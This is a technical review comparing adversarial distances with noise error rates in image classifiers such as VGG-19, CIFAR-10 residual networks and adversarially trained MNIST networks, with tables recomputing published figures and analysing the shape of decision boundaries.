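The first test used a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, for which the adversarial distance is known exactly. The noise was uniform within a ball, defined by a range of different norms, and the tolerated noise was the level at which 1.5% of noisy copies were misclassified. A single fitted constant, about 0.72, related this level to the distance. The second test used VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images, with distances computed by DeepFool. With the same constant, the formula again predicted the tolerated noise accurately across the norms.

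Impressively, a constant fitted to a linear digit classifier also works for a 19-layer network, but the formula is approximate. For Euclidean noise, it puts the tolerated length at 0.51√d times the distance to the nearest error, while the exact figure for a flat boundary is 0.46√d. A network could therefore match the formula well and still depart from the linear prediction by about 10%.

Franceschi and colleagues tested Gaussian noise that varied across each image. Its variance was proportional to brightness in bright pixels and zero in dark ones, and the total amount was the same for every image. For 30,000 ImageNet images, they measured how much of this noise made VGG-19 change its label on 15% of the noisy copies. They predicted that the noise's length would be between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the nearest error.

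A flat boundary would give 0.96√d if the network were equally sensitive to bright pixels and others. The allowed band runs from about 0.5 to 1.9 in distance ratio, so a network within it could still be far from linear. The plotted values, each an average over images with the same amount of white, mostly fell within the band. For images with a lot of white, some exceeded the upper limit, so the network tolerated more than twice as much noise as a flat boundary would suggest.

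Franceschi and colleagues suspect this is because white pixels often belong to the background. If VGG-19's output depends little on the background, noise there moves the image less towards the boundary than the same amount of noise elsewhere. The boundary could then be perfectly flat, and the assumption about which pixels matter would be wrong. One could check this by computing the strength of the noise along u for each image, as the exact formula requires.

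They also used their estimate for uniform noise to predict how coarsely one can round an image's pixel values before VGG-19 changes its answer. On 8,000 images the prediction was a good approximation, and most images kept their label even when rounded to 3 bits.

### Clean images and ordinary Gaussian noise

Ford and colleagues compared the two distances directly, using Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ, for every pixel value. Their ordinarily trained networks were a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. They plotted the distance at which PGD found an error against the σ that gave a 1% error rate, and drew a line with a slope of 2.33 to show where a linear classifier would fall. Most points lay close to the line, and an adversarially trained network departed from it the most. They concluded that, given how the networks perform under noise, adversarial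 examples are not "surprisingly" close.

Ford and colleagues give no slope, correlation or average distance ratio, so the agreement can only be judged by eye from the plot. The two medians behind each point may belong to different images, so a point can lie exactly on the line even if few of its images do. The error bars show the spread of σ and the spread of the distance separately, so they don't show how much the ratio of the two varies from image to image. The plot supports the claim that groups of images that need more noise also have more distant errors, in about the proportion that a linear classifier would show.

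Since PGD can only overestimate distances, a group that appears exactly on the line probably has a true distance ratio somewhat below 1.

The distance to the nearest error can also roughly match the linear prediction and still be a poor guide to the error rate under noise. Suppose that a network makes errors on 1% of noisy copies and its nearest error is 1.5 times as far away as the linear prediction, which might pass for rough agreement on a plot. A linear classifier with its boundary at that distance would make errors on only 0.024% of copies, about 40 times fewer. If the nearest error were instead at 0.8 times the predicted distance, the linear classifier would make errors on 3.1% of copies, about three times as many as the network.

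### Single images

The paper also gives numbers for a few individual images. The table recomputes the implied distance from the stated σ and error rate.

| Image and errors counted | σ | Noise error rate | Implied distance | Measured distance | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "frog" only | 0.04 | 0.21% (as printed) | 0.115 | 0.159 | 1.39 |
| The same, with a different error rate | 0.04 | 2.1% | 0.081 | 0.159 | 1.95 |
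| CIFAR-10 (appendix), any wrong class | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet panda, "miniature poodle" only | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 | 0.76 |

The second row is there because the printed "frog" figures contradict each other. An error rate of 2.1% would fit the printed distance of 0.081, so a decimal point was probably misplaced in either the caption or the calculation. Whichever rate is correct, the gap between the measured and implied distances corresponds to a large difference in error rate. A flat boundary at the measured distance of 0.159 would produce "frog" on only 0.0035% of noisy copies, which is one-sixtieth of the lower of the two rates. Perhaps PGD missed a closer image that the network classifies as "frog", or perhaps the "frog" region extends towards the original image from more than one side.

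The appendix image fits best and is the fairest test of the three, because the noise error rate and the attack both cover every wrong class. The true ratio is probably closer to 1 than 1.13, since the attack stopped slightly beyond the boundary. At the error it found, the network gave the wrong class a probability of 61.4%, and moving a further 0.07 in the same direction raised this to 99%. If the network's log-odds change at a constant rate along that line, the boundary is about 0.11 from the image, and the ratio is about 1.06.

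For the panda, the nearest image classified as a poodle is closer than predicted, and sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap. With a flat boundary at a distance of 0.189, 0.9% of noisy copies would be classified as poodles, nine times the reported rate. Even if the reported 0.1% was a single error in 1,000 copies, the 95% confidence interval would extend only to about 0.56%.

The researchers picked these illustrations, so we can't tell from them how much the ratio varies over a test set. But they do show that a single image can have a ratio of 1.4 or 0.76 even when the medians are near the line.

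### The indri

The closest error the attack found for the panda was the "indri" mentioned earlier, at a distance of 0.024. Spread evenly over the image, a change of this size would alter each pixel value by about a sixtieth of one step on the 256-level scale.

Any classifier, linear or not, has some images right next to its boundary, so an error this close doesn't by itself contradict the linear prediction. But a linear classifier with an error this close would label about 38% of the image's noisy copies as indris. Ford and colleagues give neither the error rate for "indri" nor the total error rate for the image.

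If the indri rate was near 38%, the panda fits the linear prediction very well. If it was 10%, the implied distance is 0.103 and the ratio is 0.23. If it was 1%, the implied distance is 0.186 and the ratio is 0.13, which would make the panda a clear failure of the prediction and an example of the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind. If more than a third of the noisy copies were indris, a class that appears once in a thousand copies would be a slightly odd choice to illustrate errors in noise. This is weak evidence that the rate was lower. Classifying a hundred noisy copies of the panda would be enough to distinguish 38% from 1%.

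### What the boundary looks like

Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices through image space. In their main figure, each slice passes through the clean image, an error from random noise and a PGD error of the same class. They coloured every point by the label the network gave it. For both the CIFAR-10 image and the panda, the two errors were in one connected region with a nearly straight edge.

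The attack targeted the class of the noise error, so the slice was bound to contain two errors with the same label. But the slice also showed an unbroken region of errors between them, which it would not have if PGD errors were in isolated pockets. At least for these images, the attack and the noise reached the same region of errors, and the attack reached a part of it much closer to the original image.

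The appendix has some more informative slices, all of the CIFAR-10 image with an error rate of 1.7% at σ = 0.05. For one of them, Ford and colleagues averaged many noise errors and gave the average to the network. If all the errors lie in a half-space, their average must too. If they surround the image, their deviations cancel and the average ends up near the clean image, which the network classifies correctly. Even with two flat boundaries at right angles, each responsible for half of the errors, the average would be on the correct side of both.

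The network got the average wrong, with a probability of 55.3% for the wrong class. So most of this image's noise errors probably lie beyond a single, fairly flat stretch of boundary. (The average was 0.33 from the clean image, which seems far for a boundary at about 0.11, but most of that is noise that had not yet averaged out. About 80 errors would leave this much.)

Another slice goes through the clean image and two separate noise errors. Both errors are very close to the boundary, but the boundary doesn't seem to come near the clean image. A flat boundary only 0.106 from the clean image would look the same, so this slice isn't evidence against a nearby error. Each noise error is about 2.8 from the clean image, but only about 0.12 of that is in the direction of the boundary. A plane through two of them therefore barely tilts towards the boundary, and a flat boundary would cross it about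 1.7 from the clean image. Noise errors alone don't show how close the nearest error is.

Other slices can look quite different from a half-space when the PGD error and the noise error belong to different classes, as Ford and colleagues show with another PGD error. One image can have several boundaries nearby, and the attack and the noise don't always cross the same one.

Fawzi and colleagues also drew slices, using the direction of the nearest error and one random direction. The boundaries were almost straight, except at corners where the regions of two wrong classes meet. Franceschi and colleagues showed similar slices for CaffeNet, another ImageNet network. Random directions are the relevant ones here because Gaussian noise has no preferred direction.

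However, flatness is hard to judge by eye at this scale. For the appendix image, the boundary is about 0.11 away and the noise about 2.8 away. If the boundary bent away from the image by another 0.11 by the time it reached the noise, the noise would have to push the image twice as far toward the boundary to cause an error, and the error rate would fall from 1.7% to about 0.001%. On a slice wide enough to show the noise, that bend would shift the line by only a twenty-fifth of the circle's radius. The slices can rule out pockets and strong curvature in the planes they show, but a boundary that looks straight may still be curved enough to make the prediction inaccurate.

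### Since 2019

The three main studies date from 2016 to 2019 and tested only convolutional networks. Nobody seems to have repeated the clean-image comparison directly since then, though some later work comes close. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) again used random subspaces, running PGD in a new one for each image. It recorded whether the attack succeeded within a set limit, whereas Fawzi and colleagues had measured the length of the smallest perturbation, so its results don't give a distance ratio for each image. Han and colleagues estimated noise error rates for individual images. A minimum-norm attack on the same images would provide the adversarial distances needed to complete the comparison.

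## What changes when a network is trained to be robust?

Write σ₁ for the noise level at which a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image. The definitions so far give

measured distance = distance ratio × 2.33 × σ₁,

so a defence can push the nearest error away in two ways. It can raise σ₁, the amount of noise that the network tolerates, and the nearest error then retreats in proportion. Or it can raise the distance ratio, by changing the shape of the boundary. If σ₁ is 0.1 and the ratio is 1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Doubling σ₁ moves it to 0.47 and keeps the network on the linear prediction. Reaching 0.47 with σ₁ still at 0.1 takes a ratio of 2, which no two-class linear classifier can have. Someone who knew only the noise error rates could have forecast the first gain but not the second.

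### Two kinds of training on photographs

Ford and colleagues tested both noise training and adversarial training. They took their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). During training, PGD could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. This training lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack with the same limit from 3.5% to 45.8%.

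For the noise-trained networks, Ford and colleagues drew a σ between 0 and 0.4 for each training image and added noise of that strength. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but had no adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released a robust one.

Noise training and adversarial training each raised both σ₁ and the measured distance on average. Noise training raised σ₁ more and adversarial training raised the distance more, so the adversarially trained network had the higher distance ratio. In the plot, it departs furthest from the linear prediction, and its errors are farther away than predicted.

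The true departure may be larger than measured, because the attack searched only up to a distance of 1. The training perturbations could have ℓ2 lengths of up to 1.74, so some images probably have their nearest error beyond the cut-off. The cut-off also makes the noise-trained networks hard to judge on images with σ₁ above 0.43, where it forces the ratio below 1.

Han and colleagues provide some evidence that training on noise keeps a network close to linear. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixel values, which is equivalent to training on an unlimited number of noisy copies. With a stronger penalty, the noise error rate predicted from a set of flat boundaries stayed accurate up to a larger σ. Part of this improvement may occur even if the network is no closer to linear, because a more robust network makes fewer errors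 at a given σ, which leaves less room for the prediction to be wrong.

Under the linear prediction, larger adversarial distances soon require error rates in noise that are hard to achieve. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. They also calculate that, if the boundary is flat, a distance of 5 to the nearest error on ImageNet, which would still be barely visible, requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ at σ = 0.6. Their ImageNet network trained at that noise level misclassified 40% of noisy test images. Large distances on ImageNet will therefore need either far better accuracy under noise or a boundary that is far from flat.

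### Which training helps more under noise?

A later benchmark seems to contradict the finding that noise training does more for noise tolerance. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in different ways. The table shows how often each version stayed correct under Gaussian noise, counting only images that it classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | σ ≈ 0.02 | σ ≈ 0.06 | σ ≈ 0.07 | σ ≈ 0.09 |
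|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 96.2% | 61.9% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% |

The σ values are estimates because Zhang and colleagues specify their noise by a radius γ (here 0.03, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12) instead of a standard deviation. At γ = 0.08, their Gaussian noise did about as much damage as uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, which has a standard deviation of 0.058. This gives σ ≈ 0.72γ, which also fits the other networks. Normal noise with standard deviation γ would have the same ratio if every value beyond ±γ were set to ±γ.

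Adversarial training does better than noise training at every noise level in the table, probably because of two differences from the earlier study. One is the strength of the training noise. Zhang and colleagues appear to have trained with a radius of about 0.03, so the strongest test noise would have been four times as strong as any noise used to train the network. Ford and colleagues trained with noise up to σ = 0.4. On shot noise, a related kind of random corruption, their noise-trained network was 84.6% accurate and their adversarially trained one 82.8%. A network trained with noise only up to σ = 0.1 did better than either, at 91.8%.

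The other difference is that the table leaves out the 16% of clean images that the adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassified. If we count these as errors under noise as well, the noise-trained network leads in accuracy by roughly 86% to 81% at σ ≈ 0.06 and falls behind only at σ ≈ 0.07.

In the benchmark, noise training also gave almost no protection against attacks. A version trained with uniform noise was 0.05% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 49.5% for the adversarially trained one. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise describes the worst-case robustness from random perturbations as near zero.

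This doesn't conflict with the longer distances that Ford and colleagues measured. These attacks were limited in ℓ∞, and if the limit was the usual 8/255, they could use perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. A linear classifier whose weights all have the same magnitude withstands such an attack only if its nearest error is at least 1.74 away in ℓ2. Its error rate under Gaussian noise would then reach 1% only at σ = 0.75. If noise training tripled a network's distance from 0.1 to 0.3, the network would still fail on nearly every image under these attacks.

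*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) also found that noise training made little difference to the share of images open to attack, in networks that told cats from aeroplanes. Strong training noise seemed to remove some of the smallest successful attacks, but it also lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that the images nearest the boundary may have become misclassified and so dropped out of the count. The remaining images would then have a longer average distance to the boundary even if it had not moved away from any of them. Comparisons of defended and undefended networks should therefore use only images that both classify correctly.

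### The MNIST exception

Madry and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, using PGD to change each pixel value by up to 0.3. It remained 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack of that size. But when Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the network was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. Adversarial training had raised the error rate under this noise about sevenfold.

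The reason lies in the network's first layer. Madry and colleagues found that it used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the filters' form as

max(0, α(x − 0.3)) or max(0, α(x − 0.7)),

where x is the pixel value and α is a positive constant. The output is zero up to the threshold and grows in proportion to the excess above it.

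Nearly all MNIST pixels are either black (0) or white (1). An attack that can change each value by at most 0.3 can't raise a black pixel above the lower threshold, so these filters remove every change to the background. The attack can darken white pixels, but not below 0.7, so they stay well above the lower threshold. On colour photographs these filters would destroy much of the picture, because the pixel values are spread over the whole range.

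Gaussian noise has no such limit. At σ = 0.3, a black pixel exceeds 0.3 whenever its noise is more than one standard deviation above zero, which happens 16% of the time. A digit has roughly 600 black pixels, so nearly 100 of them exceed 0.3.

Thresholding still removes most of the background noise, but the network probably does worse than an ordinary one because its later layers were never trained to handle the stray bright pixels that remain. During training, the thresholded background was always zero, whatever the attack did. Madry and colleagues also found a much wider range of weights in the second layer than in an ordinary network, which would amplify any stray signal.

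Other tests fit this explanation. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, turned random pixels fully black or white until the label changed. This took a median of 13.5 pixels for the adversarially trained network and 44 for an ordinary one. They also trained an ordinary network on images with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. Its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.34, the same as for the adversarially trained network and about four times the 0.08 without rounding, but its ℓ2 distance was 0.9, slightly shorter than the 1.1 without rounding.

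### What ℓ2 attacks found on MNIST

An ℓ2 attack can also get past the threshold by concentrating its perturbation on a few pixels. A perturbation of length 1.4 can raise about 20 black pixels just above 0.3, or turn nearly two of them fully white. The adversarially trained network nevertheless looked very robust in ℓ2 at first, because Madry and colleagues reported good accuracy against PGD even at a distance of 4.5.

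Schott and colleagues then ran a wider range of attacks on the released network. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance at which each attack found an error.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Perturbations made on another network | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Smallest distance from any attack in the study | 1.1 | 1.4 |

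The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, checking after each step that the label is still wrong. Unlike DeepFool and PGD, it doesn't use gradients. For a black pixel, the threshold filters are inactive and their gradient is zero, so PGD can't use the gradient to identify which pixels would matter if raised above 0.3. This doesn't weaken PGD in ℓ∞, because no permitted change reaches the threshold.

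Tramèr and Boneh retrained the network by the same recipe and found the same pattern. At an ℓ2 distance of 2, it was 78.1% accurate under PGD, 14.0% under the Boundary Attack and 11.3% when an image counted as correct only if it withstood all their ℓ2 attacks. An ordinary network scored 8.5% on that last measure, so almost none of the apparent protection was real. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports similar threshold filters in another ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, which also did poorly against attacks that use only the network's predicted labels.

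The choice of training attack matters. When Tramèr and Boneh trained with ℓ2 perturbations instead, accuracy at distance 2 was 74.7% under PGD and 71.8% under all ℓ2 attacks together. They also object to the common description of the ℓ∞-trained network as overfitted, because it does exactly what it was trained to do.

### A rough distance ratio for MNIST

These distances and the noise results allow a rough distance ratio, but the published error rates are averages over many images. An average of 1% can mean that every image has a noise error rate of 1%, or that 2% of images lie on the decision boundary and are misclassified half the time while the rest almost never are. At σ = 0.1, the typical image has an implied distance of 0.23 in the first case and a much longer distance in the second.

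The error rate on clean images helps to separate such cases, because it shows how many images are already on the wrong side. Suppose that each image has one flat boundary and that the distances to it follow a normal distribution across images, with median m and standard deviation s. Misclassified images count as negative distances. Then

clean error rate = Φ(−m/s) and noise error rate = Φ(−m/√(s² + σ²)).

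The ordinary network's error rates of 0.8% and 3.1% imply a median distance of 0.88. Its measured median is 1.1, about 1.2 times as large. The adversarially trained network's error rates of 1.6% and 21.8% imply a median distance of 0.25, and its measured median is 1.4, about 5.6 times as large. Treating the average noise error rates as rates for a single image would have given ratios of 2.0 and 6.0.

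The ordinary network's measured adversarial distance is therefore close to the linear prediction, while the adversarially trained network's is far from it. Adversarial training moved the nearest error slightly farther away but sharply reduced the network's tolerance of strong noise. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because the two studies used different ordinary networks and may have used different copies of the adversarially trained one.

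The figure of 5.6 also applies only to σ = 0.3. Schott and colleagues increased Gaussian noise until the first error appeared, and by this measure the adversarially trained network did no worse than the ordinary one, with a median noise length of 5.4 compared with 5.2. The threshold can also explain this. At σ = 0.1, only about one black pixel in a typical digit exceeds 0.3, compared with about 40 at σ = 0.2 and nearly 100 at σ = 0.3. The error rate should therefore climb steeply once the noise is strong enough, and the implied distance should fall as σ rises.

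### Newer measurements on photographs

No newer study seems to report both noise error rates and minimum ℓ2 distances for the same adversarially trained network. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives the distances for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network similar in type to the one in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Three minimum-norm attacks found errors at median distances of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.77.

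If the median distance were about 0.7, all boundaries were flat, and the distances were spread evenly from zero to well beyond the median, the share of noisy copies misclassified would be about 0.28σ. At σ ≈ 0.02 this predicts an error rate of 0.6%, and the benchmark's adversarially trained network had 0.5%. At σ ≈ 0.09 it predicts 2.5%, but the network had 8.5%. With the same boundaries and spread, that rate would require a median distance of only 0.2.

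The linear prediction thus fits well for weak noise, but for stronger noise the nearest errors are more than three times as far away as the error rate implies. The gap is in the same direction as in Ford and colleagues' plot, but this is weak evidence because the distances and the error rates come from different networks. Adversarial training may not have caused the steep rise in error rate, since the ordinarily trained network's error rate rose just as steeply, from 3.8% to 69.4% over the same range of noise.

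## How close do networks come to the bound on noisy images?

On clean images, a network's nearest error can be farther away than the linear prediction, and for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network it often was. On noisy images, the isoperimetric bound means that no classifier's median distance can exceed the implied distance. Measurements on noisy images therefore show what fraction of the largest possible median distance a network achieves.

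### The measurement

Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy to look for a nearby error, and took the median of the distances. They did this for the five networks from the clean-image comparison, three trained on CIFAR-10 (ordinarily, adversarially and with noise) and two on ImageNet (ordinarily and with noise). One set of plots fixes σ at 0.1 and shows each image's median distance against its error rate under noise. The other shows the median distance against the σ at which the image reaches a 1% error rate, so the bound is a straight line with a slope of 2.33.

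Each point in these plots is a single image, so the plots show differences between images that the medians of 50 in the clean-image plot did not. The points scatter beneath the bound, most of them close to it. Ford and colleagues describe the result as "already close to optimal" for all five networks, but they don't report the average gap.

Some of the agreement at σ = 0.1 is automatic, because the median distance and the bound are both zero if the network misclassifies at least half of an image's noisy copies. This probably applies to many images for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. A similar network in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark misclassified 69% of noisy copies at σ ≈ 0.09, which is only possible if it misclassified more than half of the copies for nearly two in five images. The plots at a 1% error rate don't have this problem.

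No classifier can exceed the bound, so a point above it must be a measurement error. Sampling can put a point slightly above the bound. If the true error rate is 1%, a count from 1,000 noisy copies can easily come out at 1.5%, where the bound is 7% lower. The median of 1,000 distances is also uncertain by about 3% either way. If a point is above the bound by much more than sampling can explain, the attack has missed closer errors.

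A weak attack also affects the points below the bound, where it makes the network look better. If the true median distance is 80% of the bound and PGD overshoots by 20%, the point appears at 96%. The true distances are therefore somewhat further below the bound than the plots show.

Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) nearly repeated the measurement in *Heating up decision boundaries*. They used 1,000 test images per network, chose the noise for each image to give a 1% error rate, and ran 400 PGD steps from each of 1,000 noisy copies. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a small LeNet on MNIST, both noise training and adversarial training brought the median distance closer to the bound. Three smaller residual networks showed the same trend, with more spread between images. A different convolutional network for MNIST did not, but its distances were fairly close to the bound under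 every kind of training.

If a network's median distance is already 90% of the bound, reshaping its decision boundary can increase that distance by at most 11% unless the network also makes fewer errors in noise. For this reason, Ford and colleagues attribute most of the adversarially trained network's gain on noisy images to its lower error rate in noise.

### The price of a longer distance

For the median noisy copy to be at least d from an error, the bound requires an error rate μ no higher than Φ(−d/σ). The table gives this limit for three distances. Its last column shows how often Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks misclassified noisy test images when trained and tested at the same σ.

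| σ | Highest μ for a distance of 0.25 | For 0.5 | For 1 | Average error rate of a network trained at this σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.04% | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | not given |
| 0.15 | 4.8% | 0.04% | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% | 37.8% |

A distance of 0.5 is a modest goal, because a perturbation of that size spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by about two steps on the 256-level scale. But reaching it requires an error rate about 500 times lower than the noise-trained network's average at σ = 0.15, and about 17 times lower at σ = 0.25.

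The limits apply to single images, whereas the last column is an average. The fewest images would miss a limit if the network misclassified every noisy copy of some images and none of the others. Even then, at least 22% of test images would miss the limit for a distance of 0.5 at σ = 0.15, and at least 36% at σ = 0.25. These shares would be larger if the errors were spread more evenly.

The errors are spread over many images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues estimated that μ was at least 0.001 for about 40% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For each of these images, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 0.31 of an error. The other 60% have lower error rates, but this doesn't show whether any are as low as the 3 in 10 million needed for a distance of 0.5. Finding out would take the splitting methods described earlier.

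The networks do much better on the images they were trained on. At σ = 0.25, the error rate on noisy training images was 0.6%, below the 2.3% needed for a distance of 0.5. The network is evidently flexible enough to achieve low error rates in noise, so the obstacle is that these low rates don't carry over to new images.

Later classifiers make far fewer errors in noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, clean the noisy image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise, and then label it with an ordinary classifier. At σ = 0.25, the combination classified about 85% of noisy CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 62.2% for Ford and colleagues' network. The bound applies to the combination as it does to a single network.

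Their results also show how the error rate varies between images. Carlini and colleagues guarantee the answers of a classifier that votes over noisy copies, and the guarantee depends on how often the underlying classifier is right. At σ = 0.25, a guarantee out to a distance of 0.5 requires an error rate μ below 2.3%. Their best version met this requirement for 65.5% of test images, based on 100,000 noisy copies of each. For nearly all of the remaining third, the median noisy copy must therefore lie within 0.5 of an error. A distance of 0.75 requires an error rate of 0.13% or less, and only 48.7% of images met that requirement.

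Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the noise patterns that the diffusion model removes least well. For their ImageNet result they appear to have used σ = 0.5, where a μ below 2.3% allows a median distance of 1. The share of images with a μ this low rose from 54% with an off-the-shelf classifier to 64% with theirs. They tested only 100 images, so the shares could be off by about ten percentage points, but a substantial minority of images clearly still had a higher μ.

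### From noisy images to clean ones

These limits don't apply to the distance from a clean image to its nearest error. In the earlier examples, that distance was far greater than the bound when a ball of correct answers surrounded the image, and well below it when a tiny pocket of errors lay nearby.

Ford and colleagues are careful to say in their conclusion that errors in noise logically imply small adversarial perturbations "of noisy images". Elsewhere, the restriction to noisy images is easier to miss. They write that better adversarial robustness brings better robustness to large random perturbations, "as the isoperimetric inequality says it must". This is true when a network is already near the bound and the distances are those of noisy images. But adversarial training usually aims to increase the distance from clean images, and the inequality doesn't imply that this must reduce errors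 in noise.

The adversarially trained MNIST network from the previous section is a counterexample. Its errors were slightly farther from clean images than an ordinary network's, but it made more errors in noise. Its average error rate at σ = 0.3 was 21.8%. For an image with that error rate, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, whereas the median distance from the clean images to an error was 1.4.

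We need an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary to infer from errors in noise that there is an error near the clean image. Gilmer's talk slides, *The Robustness Problem*, put this step under the heading "Linear Assumption". In their example, a 1% error rate on random perturbations of length 79 implies an adversarial example at a distance of 0.5. These numbers fit a 224 × 224 pixel image, for which a length of 79 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.2 and an implied distance of 0.47.

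The noisy-image results might seem to justify this assumption. Only a half-space reaches the bound exactly, so a network that comes very close to the bound may have an error set that is close to a half-space. If so, the linear prediction should also hold for the clean image.

This argument fails because a slight bend in the boundary can move the clean image's nearest error a long way while barely changing the median distance for noisy copies. Georgiev and colleagues found signs of such a bend with a more sensitive test. They started random walks of many tiny steps at the clean image and measured the share that entered the error set at any time. They compared this with the share of the surrounding ball that the error set fills, which in high dimensions is nearly the same as the share of walks that end in the error set. For a flat boundary, about twice as many walks enter the error set as end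 in it, because a walk that has just reached the boundary is equally likely to finish on either side.

The trained networks didn't match the value for a flat boundary, even when their median distances were near the isoperimetric bound. For the noise-trained and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Georgiev and colleagues suggest a boundary that curves gently around the clean image, with a radius about 12.3 times the typical length of the noise. The slices through image space discussed earlier could not rule out a bend about this slight.

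We can calculate the effect on the two distances if the boundary curves equally in every direction. The table assumes a CIFAR-10 image with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, so the bound and the implied distance are both 0.233.

| Boundary | Median distance from a noisy copy to an error | Nearest error to the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Curves gently around the image | 0.232 | 0.46 |
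| Curves equally gently the other way, around the errors | 0.232 | less than 0.01 |
| Nine flat boundaries at right angles, all equally far away | 0.16 | 0.31 |

In the second and third rows, the noisy copies are within half a percent of the bound. Both boundaries would look flat in a plot like Ford and colleagues', but the clean image's nearest error is twice as far away as predicted in one case and very close to the image in the other. The noise spreads over thousands of directions, and the boundary bends a little in each. Near the noisy copies, these bends together shift the boundary by about 0.23 towards or away from the clean image, which is roughly the implied distance.

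The last row shows that the two distances can also fall on opposite sides of the value for a half-space. Noise can push a copy of the image close to an error at any of nine boundaries, so the median falls to 69% of the bound. The clean image's nearest error is at a distance of 0.31, the upper limit given earlier for a ten-class linear classifier.

The gentle curve around the image would explain why the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network can be close to the bound on noisy images even though its errors are farther from clean images than the linear prediction. This explanation fits the noise-trained network less well, because a distance ratio near 2 should have put that network well above the line in the clean-image plot too. The attack's distance limit of 1 may have hidden some of this difference, but not for images with an implied distance below 0.5, since twice that distance is still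 under the limit.

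## Why do measured and implied distances differ?

Part of any difference can come from an attack that misses the nearest error. But even with exact measurements, the distance ratio can differ from 1 if the errors don't fill a half-space. The errors may lie behind several boundaries, one for each wrong class, or the boundary may be curved.

### Several flat boundaries

Suppose that k flat boundaries lie at the same distance D from an image, in perpendicular directions. The noise pushes the image towards each of them independently, and a noisy copy stays correct only if it crosses none of them. The error rate is therefore

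μ = 1 − Φ(D/σ)ᵏ.

The implied distance is then too short. The table shows by how much for μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, which always give an implied distance of 0.233.

| Boundaries at equal distance | Distance to the nearest error | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.233 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 1.17 |
| 9 (CIFAR-10) | 0.306 | 1.31 |
| 99 (CIFAR-100) | 0.37 | 1.60 |
| 999 (ImageNet) | 0.43 | 1.83 |

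A CIFAR-10 network can therefore reach a ratio of 1.3 with no curvature. This is close to the maximum for any arrangement of nine flat boundaries, so a much higher ratio at a 1% error rate needs a different explanation.

The ratio is largest when all nine boundaries are equally far away. If one boundary is the nearest and the other eight are 20% farther away, the ratio is 1.14. If the other eight are 50% farther away, it is 1.02. The effect is large only when several wrong classes are almost equally close.

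The angles between the boundaries matter less. In a linear classifier, each boundary separates the right class from one wrong class, so all nine depend on the right class's weights and tend to face in similar directions. If the ten weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, the shortest routes to the boundaries are 60° apart instead of 90°, and the ratio for nine boundaries falls only from 1.31 to 1.29.

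With flat boundaries, the ratio is at least 1 if we count errors into every wrong class, because the nearest boundary alone causes as many errors as the linear prediction requires. But it is at most 1 if we count errors into only one wrong class, as Ford and colleagues did for the "frog" and "miniature poodle" examples. A linear classifier predicts "frog" only where the frog score is higher than every other class's score, which makes the frog region convex. The whole region therefore lies beyond a plane through its nearest point, so noise lands in it at most as often as in a half-space at that distance.

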